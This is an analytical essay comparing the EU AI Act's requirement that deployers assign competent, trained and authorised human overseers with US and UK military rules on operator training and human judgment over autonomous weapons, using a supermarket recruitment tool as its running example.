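# Competence, Training and Authority of Human Overseers: Military Doctrine and the EU AI Act's Duty on Deployers

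## The military and civilian rules on who oversees a machine

Article 26(2) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use certain AI systems to "assign human oversight to natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, those people must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not define any of these four terms, or specify how many hours of training are enough or how senior the person must be.

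Armed forces have dealt with similar questions for much longer, because they must decide who may operate a weapon, after what training and on whose orders. The United States has had a written policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, and it goes further than the AI Act's duty on deployers in assigning responsibility for preparing people for the job. The two sets of rules bind different bodies for different purposes, but both assume that a person can keep a machine's mistakes from doing harm, which is true only if the person is capable of doing so.

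### The provider builds, the deployer staffs

Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that scores thousands of applications for shop jobs and ranks them for a recruiter. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider because it developed the system, or had someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The supermarket is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority and not for private purposes. If it had built the tool for its own use, it would be both provider and deployer. The recruiter is the overseer if the supermarket gives her the job of monitoring the tool and stepping in when its output should not be followed.

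Article 26(2) applies only to high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first is that the AI is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device or lift, and the product needs an outside assessment. The second is that the system has a use listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in areas including education, credit scoring, policing and employment. The list explicitly includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. A provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it does only minor preparatory work and poses no significant risk. This exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, and scoring applicants on their personal histories looks very much like profiling.

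The Act splits oversight duties between the two companies. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design must let an overseer understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also help her stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For the recruitment tool, this might mean a screen that shows what lowered an applicant's score and a control that lets the recruiter move the applicant back up the ranking.

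Article 26(2) covers the people who oversee the system and places the duty on the deployer. The software company that provides the tool does not choose the recruiter who oversees it, and has probably never met her. The supermarket that deploys the tool knows her well but usually cannot examine how the model works. The provider must describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, and the deployer must follow those instructions. Neither company has to certify that this recruiter can oversee this tool.

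Article 14 allows a provider either to build a safeguard into the system or to specify one for the deployer to carry out. The software company might specify, for example, that a second recruiter should review a sample of rejected applications every week. The supermarket then has to arrange the review, but Article 26(3) preserves a deployer's freedom "to organise its own resources and activities" when it implements the provider's measures. The supermarket can therefore decide whether the second recruiter sits in head office or works for a contractor.

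The obligations in Article 26(1) and (2) are "without prejudice to" the deployer's freedom over its internal organisation. The better reading is that this freedom concerns the means of implementing oversight and so presupposes that somebody implements it. If it covered staffing decisions that made oversight impossible, the requirement of "necessary support" would have no effect. Still, the wording allows a deployer short of staff to argue that the law requires an overseer but leaves the number of applications she handles in an hour to the deployer. The argument will probably come up over workload before it comes up over anything else.

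A deployer also needs an overseer to help it meet its other duties under Article 26. The supermarket must monitor the tool in operation and keep its automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. These duties fall on the company, but the first sign of trouble is likely to be something odd on the recruiter's screen, such as every applicant with a gap in employment being ranked at the bottom. The company can act on it only if she recognises the problem and somebody listens to her.

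### When the duty starts

None of this binds the supermarket yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and, according to the law firm Cooley, entered into force on 27 July.

The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation. The reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the same change as a delay of 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for products, whose rules were originally due in August 2027. Recruitment software falls under the earlier date, since the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists AI used in employment among the deferred Annex III systems.

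The recital in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards, which providers need to show that their systems comply, and to late national arrangements for governance and assessment. These reasons have little to do with overseers, but deployers also got the extra time. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the final text uses fixed dates instead of the Commission's proposed mechanism, which would have tied the start to readiness. If the standards are late again, deployers will get more time only if the EU legislates again.

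As adopted in 2024, the Act exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A supermarket that buys recruitment software before then and never takes a major upgrade might therefore use it to score applicants for years without having to assign a competent overseer under Article 26(2).

### The military exclusion

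Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not the type of organisation, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. According to the Act's preamble, the exclusion exists because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and because public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

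The Act's military exclusion applies only where a system is supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a software company sells a scoring tool to both supermarkets and a defence ministry, the company remains bound as a provider because the product also has a civilian purpose, while the ministry's own military use stays outside the Act. If a police force borrows an army's image-recognition system to look for suspects, that use falls under the Act even though the system was developed for the military.

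The civilian overseer and the military operator fall under separate regimes, and neither regime fills gaps in the other. The Pentagon's policy, including its training standards, binds neither civilian deployers such as supermarkets nor European armies. The AI Act regulates companies and public bodies from outside, through authorities that can impose fines, whereas a Pentagon directive is an internal order from the department's leadership.

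### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from November 2012. It classifies weapons by what they can do without a person. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", which means a person can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

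If the recruitment tool ranks applicants and the recruiter picks people to interview from the list, it resembles the semi-autonomous case. If it sends out rejections by itself while she watches and can stop it, it resembles the supervised case. The analogy is loose because a company can withdraw a rejection letter.

The directive's central requirement for all these weapons is that their design must allow both the commander and the operator to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compared the current text with the 2012 version line by line and found this language unchanged (CNAS, 2023).

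Like the AI Act's "necessary", "appropriate" is vague, as critics have long noted. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what an appropriate level is or who determines it. American officials defend the vagueness as deliberate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level fits every case. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* traces the same defence to a 2016 statement by the US mission to the United Nations, which argued that the right level changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. This defence has some merit, since a ship's crew under missile attack has only seconds to act, while a staff planning a strike may have days.

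It answers only half of the objection, because a flexible standard needs somebody to apply it. For many autonomous weapons, the directive gives that job to two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who must approve the weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. At the second approval, they must verify that the interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment. Semi-autonomous weapons skip this review, as do certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles, and the deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need. Where the review is skipped or waived, the complaint by Human Rights Watch still largely applies. Even so, the supermarket faces no comparable review, since no official has to examine the recruiter's preparation before the scoring tool goes live.

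Sources also disagree about when the judgment has to happen. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy, interprets the standard to mean that commanders and operators must be able to understand, intervene in and override a system. Just Security describes a looser standard that doesn't require anyone to have constant control of the weapon. The directive's definitions favour the looser reading, because they include a separate class of supervised autonomous weapons, which would be unnecessary if every autonomous weapon had to let an operator intervene during an engagement. People can exercise much of their judgment before launch, when they choose the place, time and target. The weapon must then complete its engagements within limits consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or seek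 further operator input.

Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, concerns oversight while the system is in use. A recruiter who sets the scoring criteria on Monday and returns on Friday to collect the shortlist might have exercised judgment in the Pentagon's sense, but she has not overseen the tool in the sense of Article 14.

### Operators, commanders and the chain of command

The directive defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". The AI Act uses the same word for the companies in the supply chain, including deployers. A commander is the officer who holds authority over a force and answers for how it is used. The most senior commanders in the directive are the combatant commanders, who lead American forces in a region or for a particular function. They must use each weapon in ways consistent with its design, its testing and its operators' training.

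The chain of command links the operator to the commander. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 defines it as the succession of properly designated people through whom "authority, direction, and control" run in pursuit of a lawful aim. Under the directive, everyone who authorises, directs or carries out the use of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that state when, where and against whom a force may use weapons.

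The AI Act assigns far fewer roles than the military rules. Article 26(2) creates only one position, the overseer. The recruiter presumably has a manager with views on how quickly the vacancies should be filled, but the article gives no role to anyone above the overseer.

The two regimes also divide responsibility differently. Contractors build most American weapons, yet the directive makes the army, navy and air force departments responsible both for ensuring that trained operators can readily understand the interface and for certifying that operators have been trained. A department that fields a confusing screen therefore has to train its own people to cope with it. Under the civilian rules, the seller is responsible for the interface and the customer for the training, so the customer has to deal with a confusing screen it did not design.

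The military model also has a gap. The directive, the best-known American rule on human judgment, applies only to weapon systems. It covers autonomy inside a weapon that cues or prioritises targets for an operator, but it is much less clear whether it covers separate software that recommends targets to a headquarters. That software may be the military tool most like a system that scores job applicants. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

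### A directive under revision

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 may not last. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the chain-of-command definition. It orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The update is to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also calls for faster adoption and for removing unnecessary barriers to deployment.

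In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, argued that the compressed deadline raised serious questions about whether anyone had analysed the risks to American personnel. He also warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

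*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft Senate defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and spell out part of what it means: supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or terminate, manual control as a fail-safe, and adequate monitoring data for the people in charge. The list is close to Article 14 of the EU AI Act and, like that article, mostly describes the machine. The House version of the bill left more to the Pentagon, and in the summer of 2026 it was uncertain whether the Senate text would pass.

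No revised directive had appeared publicly by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The memorandum required the Pentagon to issue an update but not to publish it, so a new version could exist unpublished. Any comparison with the AI Act therefore has to start from the January 2023 version, the latest public one. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising the people who will work with these machines. Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memo of 30 November, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets out plans for a single headquarters for drone and robotic warfare by October 2027. The memo gave 4 December as the target date for directing the armed services on career fields in robotics.

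## Competence: what an overseer must be able to do

Competence is the ability to oversee a given system in a given use. The supermarket's recruiter may be competent to oversee the scoring tool while it ranks applicants for shelf-stacking jobs, but not once the company uses it to rank pharmacists, because she cannot tell a good ranking of pharmacists from a bad one.

Competence is easily confused with training, qualification, certification and currency. Training is meant to produce competence. A qualification is the status a person holds after meeting a standard, and certification is a responsible body's formal statement that she has met it. Currency means she has done the task recently enough to still be good at it. Each of these is evidence of competence, but a person can have all of them and still lack the ability, for instance because the provider replaced the model last month. She can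 also be competent without any paperwork. Article 26(2) lists competence and training as separate requirements, so an attendance certificate from a half-day course should not be enough to satisfy both.

Armed forces separate these terms more carefully than the AI Act does, though they have also had trouble with the labels. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an American instruction on predicting civilian harm from a strike, swapped the meanings of "qualified" and "certified" because its users wanted standard terms. Anyone comparing two military documents therefore has to check how each defines these words.

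### The abilities implied by Article 14

Article 14(4) of the AI Act comes closest to defining an overseer's competence. It lists what the provider's design must enable overseers to do. No provision equates that list with competence under Article 26(2). But a button that reverses a ranking does not help a recruiter who cannot tell when to press it, so a deployer can sensibly read the list as five abilities: understanding the system's limits, staying aware of automation bias, interpreting the output, deciding when not to use the system or its output, and intervening or stopping the system.

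In its guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), treats knowing the system's limits and interpreting its output as forms of understanding. It puts the other three abilities under the overseer's autonomy from the system. By this classification, a course on how the model works covers only two of the five abilities.

Article 14 requires only that overseers be aware of automation bias, but a person can be aware of a bias and still act on it. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a classification suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience.

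The list of five abilities also fails to mention knowledge of the field in which the system works. Interpreting a score "correctly" and deciding when to reverse it presumably both require such knowledge, but a provider could satisfy Article 14(4) with a clear interface and leave the deployer to find someone who knows about hiring.

Article 14(5) also requires "competence, training and authority" of the people who check matches from systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two such people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The Act thus adds a second overseer without setting a higher standard for either. National or EU lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

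### Instructions and AI literacy

Much of what an overseer must learn comes from the provider's instructions for use, which make the abstract abilities concrete. Article 13 requires the instructions to state, among other things, the system's purpose, its level of accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may create risks. If the software company has found that its tool scores applicants with foreign work histories less accurately, and says so in the instructions, the recruiter who must understand the tool's limits has a specific one to look for. If the company leaves this out, she will have to discover it herself.

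Recital 91, in the Act's preamble, adds that the necessary competence includes, in particular, an adequate level of AI literacy, both for overseers and for the staff who carry out the instructions for use. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Recitals help courts interpret the law but do not create duties by themselves.

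Article 4 sets out the general duty on AI literacy, which the EU softened in July 2026. The original text required providers and deployers to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. *EU AI Act* (2026), by the German learning platform AI Campus, explains that they must still take measures to support the development of AI literacy among employees and others acting for them, but need not guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level. AI Campus welcomed the change as pragmatic.

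The change to Article 4 probably matters little for most staff, but it makes Article 26(2) more important for overseers, because that article still requires people "who have" the necessary competence. A supermarket that offers every recruiter an online course can meet the amended Article 4 even if one of them learns nothing from it, but it would not meet Article 26(2) if it assigned oversight to that recruiter. Article 26(2) will not apply to recruitment tools until December 2027, so for now the AI Act obliges the supermarket only to support the recruiter's learning.

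### What official guidance adds

A deployer looking for more detail will find several official documents, but none is binding and few were written for its situation. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems mainly explain which systems count as high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the guidelines, involving a human does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because it does not change the system's purpose. Oversight is instead a condition for complying with the rules. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 June 2026, according to Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, and the final version will only guide enforcement.

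A definition of competence would fit more naturally in the Commission's planned guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers. The European Office of Cyprus's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists these guidelines as due in 2026, along with separate ones on the high-risk requirements.

The draft European standard on oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. It was still in development in December 2025, when AESIA published its guide. Even a finished standard would help the supermarket only indirectly. Under the Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the design requirements, including those in Article 14. That presumption benefits the software company but does not cover the supermarket's choice of recruiter.

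AESIA's own guide, dated 10 December 2025, grew out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, in which companies tried out the Act's requirements with officials. The agency offers it as practical advice until the standards arrive and plans to update it to reflect the 2026 amendments. The guide distinguishes three kinds of oversight: human involvement in every decision, which AESIA considers often impossible or undesirable; control over the system's operation; and command over whether and how to use the system. AESIA argues that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more demanding the other checks must be.

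One of AESIA's examples is a smart insulin pump. A faulty sensor misreads a patient's blood, the system proposes the wrong dose, and the patient takes it without a doctor's review. AESIA uses the case to show why human oversight is needed. The case also shows that the overseer must understand diabetes, because a reviewer who understood only the software might have approved the dose.

The EDPS paper, published on 23 September 2025, disclaims any legal interpretation of the Act. Its most useful contribution is to define effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. The American law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) notes that the paper treats the operator's intentions and expertise as a condition of effective oversight, along with the power to intervene and access to information.

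The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions published on 26 May, is more concrete. It fills the gap in Article 14(4) with a question about whether users "are qualified in the relevant domain". It also recommends an up-to-date competency matrix, a table of the attributes an institution wants in each role dealing with a critical system. It recommends that institutions periodically test how well people decide without the system's help, and insert artificial anomalies into the work to measure how accurately and quickly operators respond. The EDPS cautions that the checklist is not a formal compliance test, but it is the only one of these documents that gives an employer a way to find out whether a particular person is competent.

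Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argued that neither the AI Act nor the EU's data protection law adequately addresses the qualitative aspects of oversight. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complained that nobody says "who exactly the person is". The complaint is fair about the binding law but somewhat less so about the EDPS checklist, which a company such as a supermarket could adopt voluntarily.

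### Qualified for a named task

The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, uses wording much like the AI Act's. It requires staff who work with AI to be "suitably qualified and experienced" for their roles and for the nature of the AI. The rules cover administrative systems as well as weapons, and they mention human resources software as a use that needs extra governance. They would therefore apply to an army recruiter overseeing the same scoring tool as the supermarket's recruiter.

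"Suitably" is no more exact than "necessary", but JSP 936 makes a nominated person in each of the ministry's main budget-holding organisations responsible for ensuring that its staff meet the standard. Until people are competent, the organisation must give them appropriate training and supervision. If it lacks expertise of its own, it must bring in outsiders to supervise its staff and develop their skills. Supervision is therefore the default under the British rule, whereas a supermarket under Article 26(2) could leave its recruiter alone with the tool on her first day and argue later about whether that was adequate.

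The ministry describes competency as specific to its context, and acknowledged in November 2024 that it had no set competency profiles for any AI-specific role. JSP 936 says the ministry's organisations "should" analyse what each role requires, which makes this recommended practice rather than compulsory, as "must" would. A cover note calls the document an aiming point. A later Ministry of Defence report on responsible AI still described JSP 936 as the ministry's principal policy framework for AI, so the missing profiles matter. Without them, the nominated person has to decide what "suitably" means for each job, much as the supermarket does.

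Older military tasks have much firmer standards. One such task is collateral damage estimation, which means predicting how far a weapon's effects would reach beyond its target and, at the most detailed of five levels of analysis, how many civilians they might hurt. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) shows how the American armed forces qualify people to do this.

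To enter the course, students need a secret-level security clearance and familiarity with the governing instruction. The course lasts five training days, or about 40 hours, including 18.5 hours of lectures and 12 hours of practical exercises. Students then take two exams. In the practical exam, they have 90 minutes to work through estimates, or 105 if they use a calculator. In the written exam, they have an hour to show that they know the method. They need at least 80% on each. A student who fails either exam cannot retake it and must repeat the whole course after remedial instruction, usually by enrolling in a later one.

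All the American schools use the same bank of questions, and so do partner schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands and one run by NATO. Their graduates have all met the same standard, so staff at a headquarters that receives an analyst from another service know what the analyst's qualification covers.

Passing the course still does not qualify an analyst to make estimates for real strikes. Under the 2015 instruction, his unit first had to certify him. It checked that he had graduated and could use its tools, and it required him to make accurate estimates while supervised by a certified analyst. If the unit supported a combatant command, he also had to learn the targeting policies and rules of engagement for that theatre. An analyst who made no estimates for twelve months had to recertify. The Pentagon has since replaced that edition, most recently in July 2024, and the renewal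 terms may have changed.

It is sensible for the school to test whether the analyst understands the method, which is the same everywhere, and for the workplace to test whether he can apply it with the software used in a particular campaign. But the syllabus has only one lesson on automated estimation. It lasts an hour, comes after both exams and does not count towards the qualification, because the schools differ in what software they can run. An analyst can therefore qualify without showing that he would notice a wrong answer from the automated tool, which leaves the local certification to test this.

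The analyst's task is also narrow. Under the 2015 edition, he was not primarily responsible for positively identifying the target, so he might produce a flawless estimate for the wrong building. And a score of 80% on questions with known answers does not measure how often he would catch a mistake during a night shift. With that score, the military still knows more about its analyst than the supermarket will have to know about its recruiter, and the supermarket could copy the approach cheaply. It could test her on past applications that experienced colleagues had already ranked, then have her work on the live tool under supervision, and repeat the exercise if she spent a year away.

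### When an overseer makes things worse

A competent overseer should leave fewer errors than the system would make alone. Simple arithmetic shows that a conscientious person can easily fail to meet this standard, even though it sounds low.

Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of those errors that the overseer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. Without her, the error rate is *e*. With her, it is *e*·(1−*h*) + *f*·(1−*e*): the errors she missed plus the ones she created. She reduces errors only if

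*h*·*e* > *f*·(1−*e*).

Suppose the tool decides on 1,000 applications and gets 5% of them wrong, making 50 errors and 950 correct decisions. The recruiter catches 60% of the errors, which leaves 20. If she also overrides 4% of the correct decisions, she adds 38 new errors and the total rises from 50 to 58. If she overrides only 1% of them, she adds about 10 and the total falls to about 30. She reduces the total only if she overrides fewer than about 3.2% of the correct decisions.

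| System's error rate (*e*) | Errors caught (*h*) | Correct outputs wrongly overridden (*f*) | Errors per 1,000 without overseer | Errors per 1,000 with overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 4% | 50 | 58 |
| 5% | 60% | 1% | 50 | about 30 |
| 5% | 100% | 6% | 50 | 57 |
| 1% | 60% | 1% | 10 | about 14 |

An overseer who catches every error still does harm if she wrongly overrides 6% of the correct outputs, because correct outputs far outnumber errors. In the last row, the recruiter who cut errors from 50 to 30 on the old tool raises them from 10 to 14 on a better one, although her skill is unchanged. As systems improve, overseers have to become more selective, so a person whom the company rightly judged competent last year may not be competent after an upgrade. The EDPS checklist calls for institutions to re-evaluate their oversight procedures whenever they update the system, because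 a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete. The arithmetic gives a second reason to re-evaluate, which applies even if only the system's accuracy changes.

The inequality holds exactly when more than half of the overseer's overrides are right. In the bad case above, 30 of her 68 overrides are right, compared with 30 of about 40 in the good case. The EDPS suggests override frequency as one possible performance indicator, next to the error detection rate, but counting overrides is not enough. A recruiter with 40 overrides per 1,000 cases might have corrected 30 errors and made 10, which leaves 30 errors in the final decisions, or corrected 10 and made 30, which leaves 70. The deployer has to examine a sample of the overrides to tell which happened, and it can plant errors to find out how many she misses.

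The calculation depends on two assumptions. One is that every justified override produces the right answer. In practice, the recruiter may correctly see that a score is wrong but still put the applicant in the wrong place. If only 80% of her justified overrides lead to the right result, the break-even rate of wrongful overrides falls from 3.2% to about 2.5%.

The other assumption is that all errors are equally serious, and in most uses they aren't. A good applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects loses the job, while a recruiter who reverses a justified rejection wastes an hour of the supermarket's time on an interview. Her 30 corrections make up for her 38 mistakes if rejecting a good applicant is about 1.3 times as bad as holding a needless interview, so a company might reasonably want a recruiter who overrides too often. For a commander, both errors can endanger lives, because cancelling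 a lawful strike can put his own troops in danger and approving a mistaken one can kill civilians. Each deployer has to decide how to weigh the errors before it can call an overseer competent.

Hiring is also difficult because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done. The provider's instructions may give a figure for accuracy, but the supermarket can only estimate *h* and *f* by having experienced people agree on the right answers to a test set. The agreed answers may be wrong, but estimates based on them are much better than none.

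### The domain expert and the system expert

The two candidates for the oversight job might be someone who has recruited shop staff for twenty years but has never used the tool, and a data analyst who helped install it but has never hired anybody.

The veteran can judge an application on its merits, which is what most overrides require, but she does not know what the scores mean or which applicants the tool tends to misjudge. If she trusts her own judgement, she may override every ranking she would not have produced herself, which raises *f*. She may instead defer to the software if it impresses her. The EDPS notes that operators often feel unqualified to challenge a system that works on complex or specialised data. The radiologists in the mammogram study were experts in the same position, and wrong suggestions led them to make mistakes.

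The Boeing 737 MAX is a more serious example. Its automated system, MCAS, could push the nose down unexpectedly. The EDPS attributes pilots' difficulty in overriding MCAS partly to poor transparency and inadequate training, and links these failures to the two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. The pilots had expertise in flying, but they did not know enough about this particular aircraft, and the manufacturer was in the best position to teach them.

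The analyst has the opposite weakness. He would quickly notice if an update sent every applicant with a career break to the bottom of the list, because he looks at the distribution of scores and knows what it was last month. He also knows exactly where the stop control is. But if he were shown a single application from a former school cook who wants to work on the delicatessen counter, he couldn't tell whether the tool had undervalued her. His *h* would be poor for individual mistakes but might be better than the veteran's for systematic ones.

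So neither of them is competent for the whole task alone. Article 26(2) refers to "natural persons" in the plural and doesn't stop the supermarket from splitting the job, with the veteran reviewing individual cases and the analyst watching the overall pattern. Each then needs competence for a defined share of the work. The risk is that they don't share what they notice. The veteran may see three odd rejections in a week and never mention them to the analyst, who could have found three hundred similar ones across all the cases.

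If the supermarket can afford only one overseer, the veteran is the better choice for reviewing individual applications, because a company can explain a scoring tool to an experienced recruiter far faster than an analyst can gain twenty years of hiring experience. For a system whose mistakes show up only in aggregate, the analyst could be the better choice. Many firms may no longer have a veteran to choose. McClune describes companies that let senior staff go to pay for AI and then hired them back as contractors, often at higher rates, to supervise the software that had replaced them.

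### A licence for overseers?

The EU could settle some of this by requiring a licence, as it does for lorry drivers. A recruiter or loan officer would pass an exam before overseeing a high-risk system, and an inspector could check her licence in a minute instead of reconstructing what she knew on a given day. She could take the licence to another employer. It might also strengthen her position against a manager who thinks she overrides the system too often. The collateral damage course shows that several countries can share one exam on difficult material and require people to pass it.

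That exam works because it tests one method with one owner. The Joint Staff controls the instruction, the school controls the questions, and the method is the same in Virginia and the Netherlands. High-risk AI has no comparable method or owner. A general licence would have to cover tools that score job applicants and tools that read scans, made by competing companies that can change their models at any time. It could test AI literacy and some facts about automation bias, but not whether the holder would recognise a bad ranking of pharmacists. The school also seats at most 30 students at a time, and the EU would have to examine far more people.

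Deployers could also use a licence to defend themselves against accusations of careless oversight. The more official the certificates looked, the less anyone might ask about the error rate. Airline pilots hold some of the most demanding civilian licences, but licensing could not teach the 737 MAX crews what Boeing had not adequately explained. The political trend is also against a licence. The EU has just relaxed the duty on AI literacy, partly to spare companies from guaranteeing what each employee knows, and is unlikely to start examining employees individually.

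The American two-step model would transfer better than a single licence. Many high-risk uses already have something like the first step, because doctors and some other professionals must qualify in their field before they practise. They lack the second step, a local certification that a particular person can catch a particular system's mistakes without adding too many of her own. A deployer could certify its overseers itself with a test set and a supervised trial, and repeat the process after a long absence or a major update. Recruiters need no licence to practise, so their test set would also have to cover knowledge of hiring. Deployers would be assessing their own overseers, which is a real weakness, but an inspector could at least ask to see the assessment.

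## Training: what instruction and practice achieve

Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the necessary training, but it does not specify a syllabus, number of hours, test, renewal period or certifying body. It is therefore unclear whether the supermarket's recruiter needs a week of supervised practice on the scoring tool or only a half-hour video. Article 9 helps a little by requiring the provider, when managing the system's risks, to consider what training it can expect deployers to have and to offer them training "where appropriate". The software company may therefore run a course on its tool, but the supermarket still decides what training its recruiter needs.

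The American armed forces have more written rules on this, but their experience of trained crews shooting down friendly aircraft is more instructive.

### What the American services must certify

Paragraph 2.9.b(7) is one of three parts of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 that deal with training. It requires the heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to certify that operators have been trained in a system's capabilities, in doctrine, and in tactics, techniques and procedures. The training must prepare operators to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, including rules that the department can reasonably expect to apply later.

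Paragraph 2.9.b(8) requires the same officials to establish training and review it periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy is trying to interfere. The certification duty does not mention commanders.

The last part, paragraph 4.1.d, covers the senior review before certain autonomous weapons enter service. The review requires a demonstration that training and the interface allow appropriate judgment. Reviewers must also verify that adequate training is available, periodically reviewed and used by operators and commanders.

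A certificate that operators "have been trained" records only that instruction took place, so a service could truthfully issue one for a crew that attended every session and learned little. The review before fielding requires a demonstration, which comes much closer to measuring a result. But the supervised defensive systems exempt from this review are among the weapons that leave operators the least time to think.

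None of the three paragraphs sets a number of hours, a pass mark or a renewal interval. The directive leaves those to the services, much as Article 26(2) leaves them to the deployer. The directive adds a certifying official, a list of subjects and a duty to review the training. The supermarket could adopt the list with few changes: what the tool can do, the company's hiring policy, the steps for handling a doubtful score, and discrimination law in place of the law of war.

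The United States has also promoted a broader commitment abroad, launching the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. By 1 November that year, 32 states had endorsed it (Lieber Institute, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, 2023), and by October 2024 nearly 60 had (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Under its measure G, states should train personnel "who use or approve the use of" military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgments in context and to mitigate the risk of automation bias. This covers the officer who approves a strike as well as the person at the console. The declaration is not legally binding and offers no method for reducing the bias.

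Section 5(c) of NSPM-11, the White House's memorandum of June 2026, gave the director of national intelligence and the defense secretary 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop and implement a more general "AI for National Security Curriculum". It is to train relevant personnel to use AI systems in line with official guidance and keep them informed about what the most advanced systems can and cannot do. The curriculum should reach intelligence analysts and headquarters staff, whose software Directive 3000.09 may not cover. It resembles the AI literacy that the AI Act promotes, and the memorandum does not require a test at the end.

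### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. It entered service in January 1984 with a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles from the early 1970s. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, most recently at the Army Research Laboratory. Safeguard's computer was meant to control the defence against the opening salvo of a nuclear war, at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and misidentification is much more likely.

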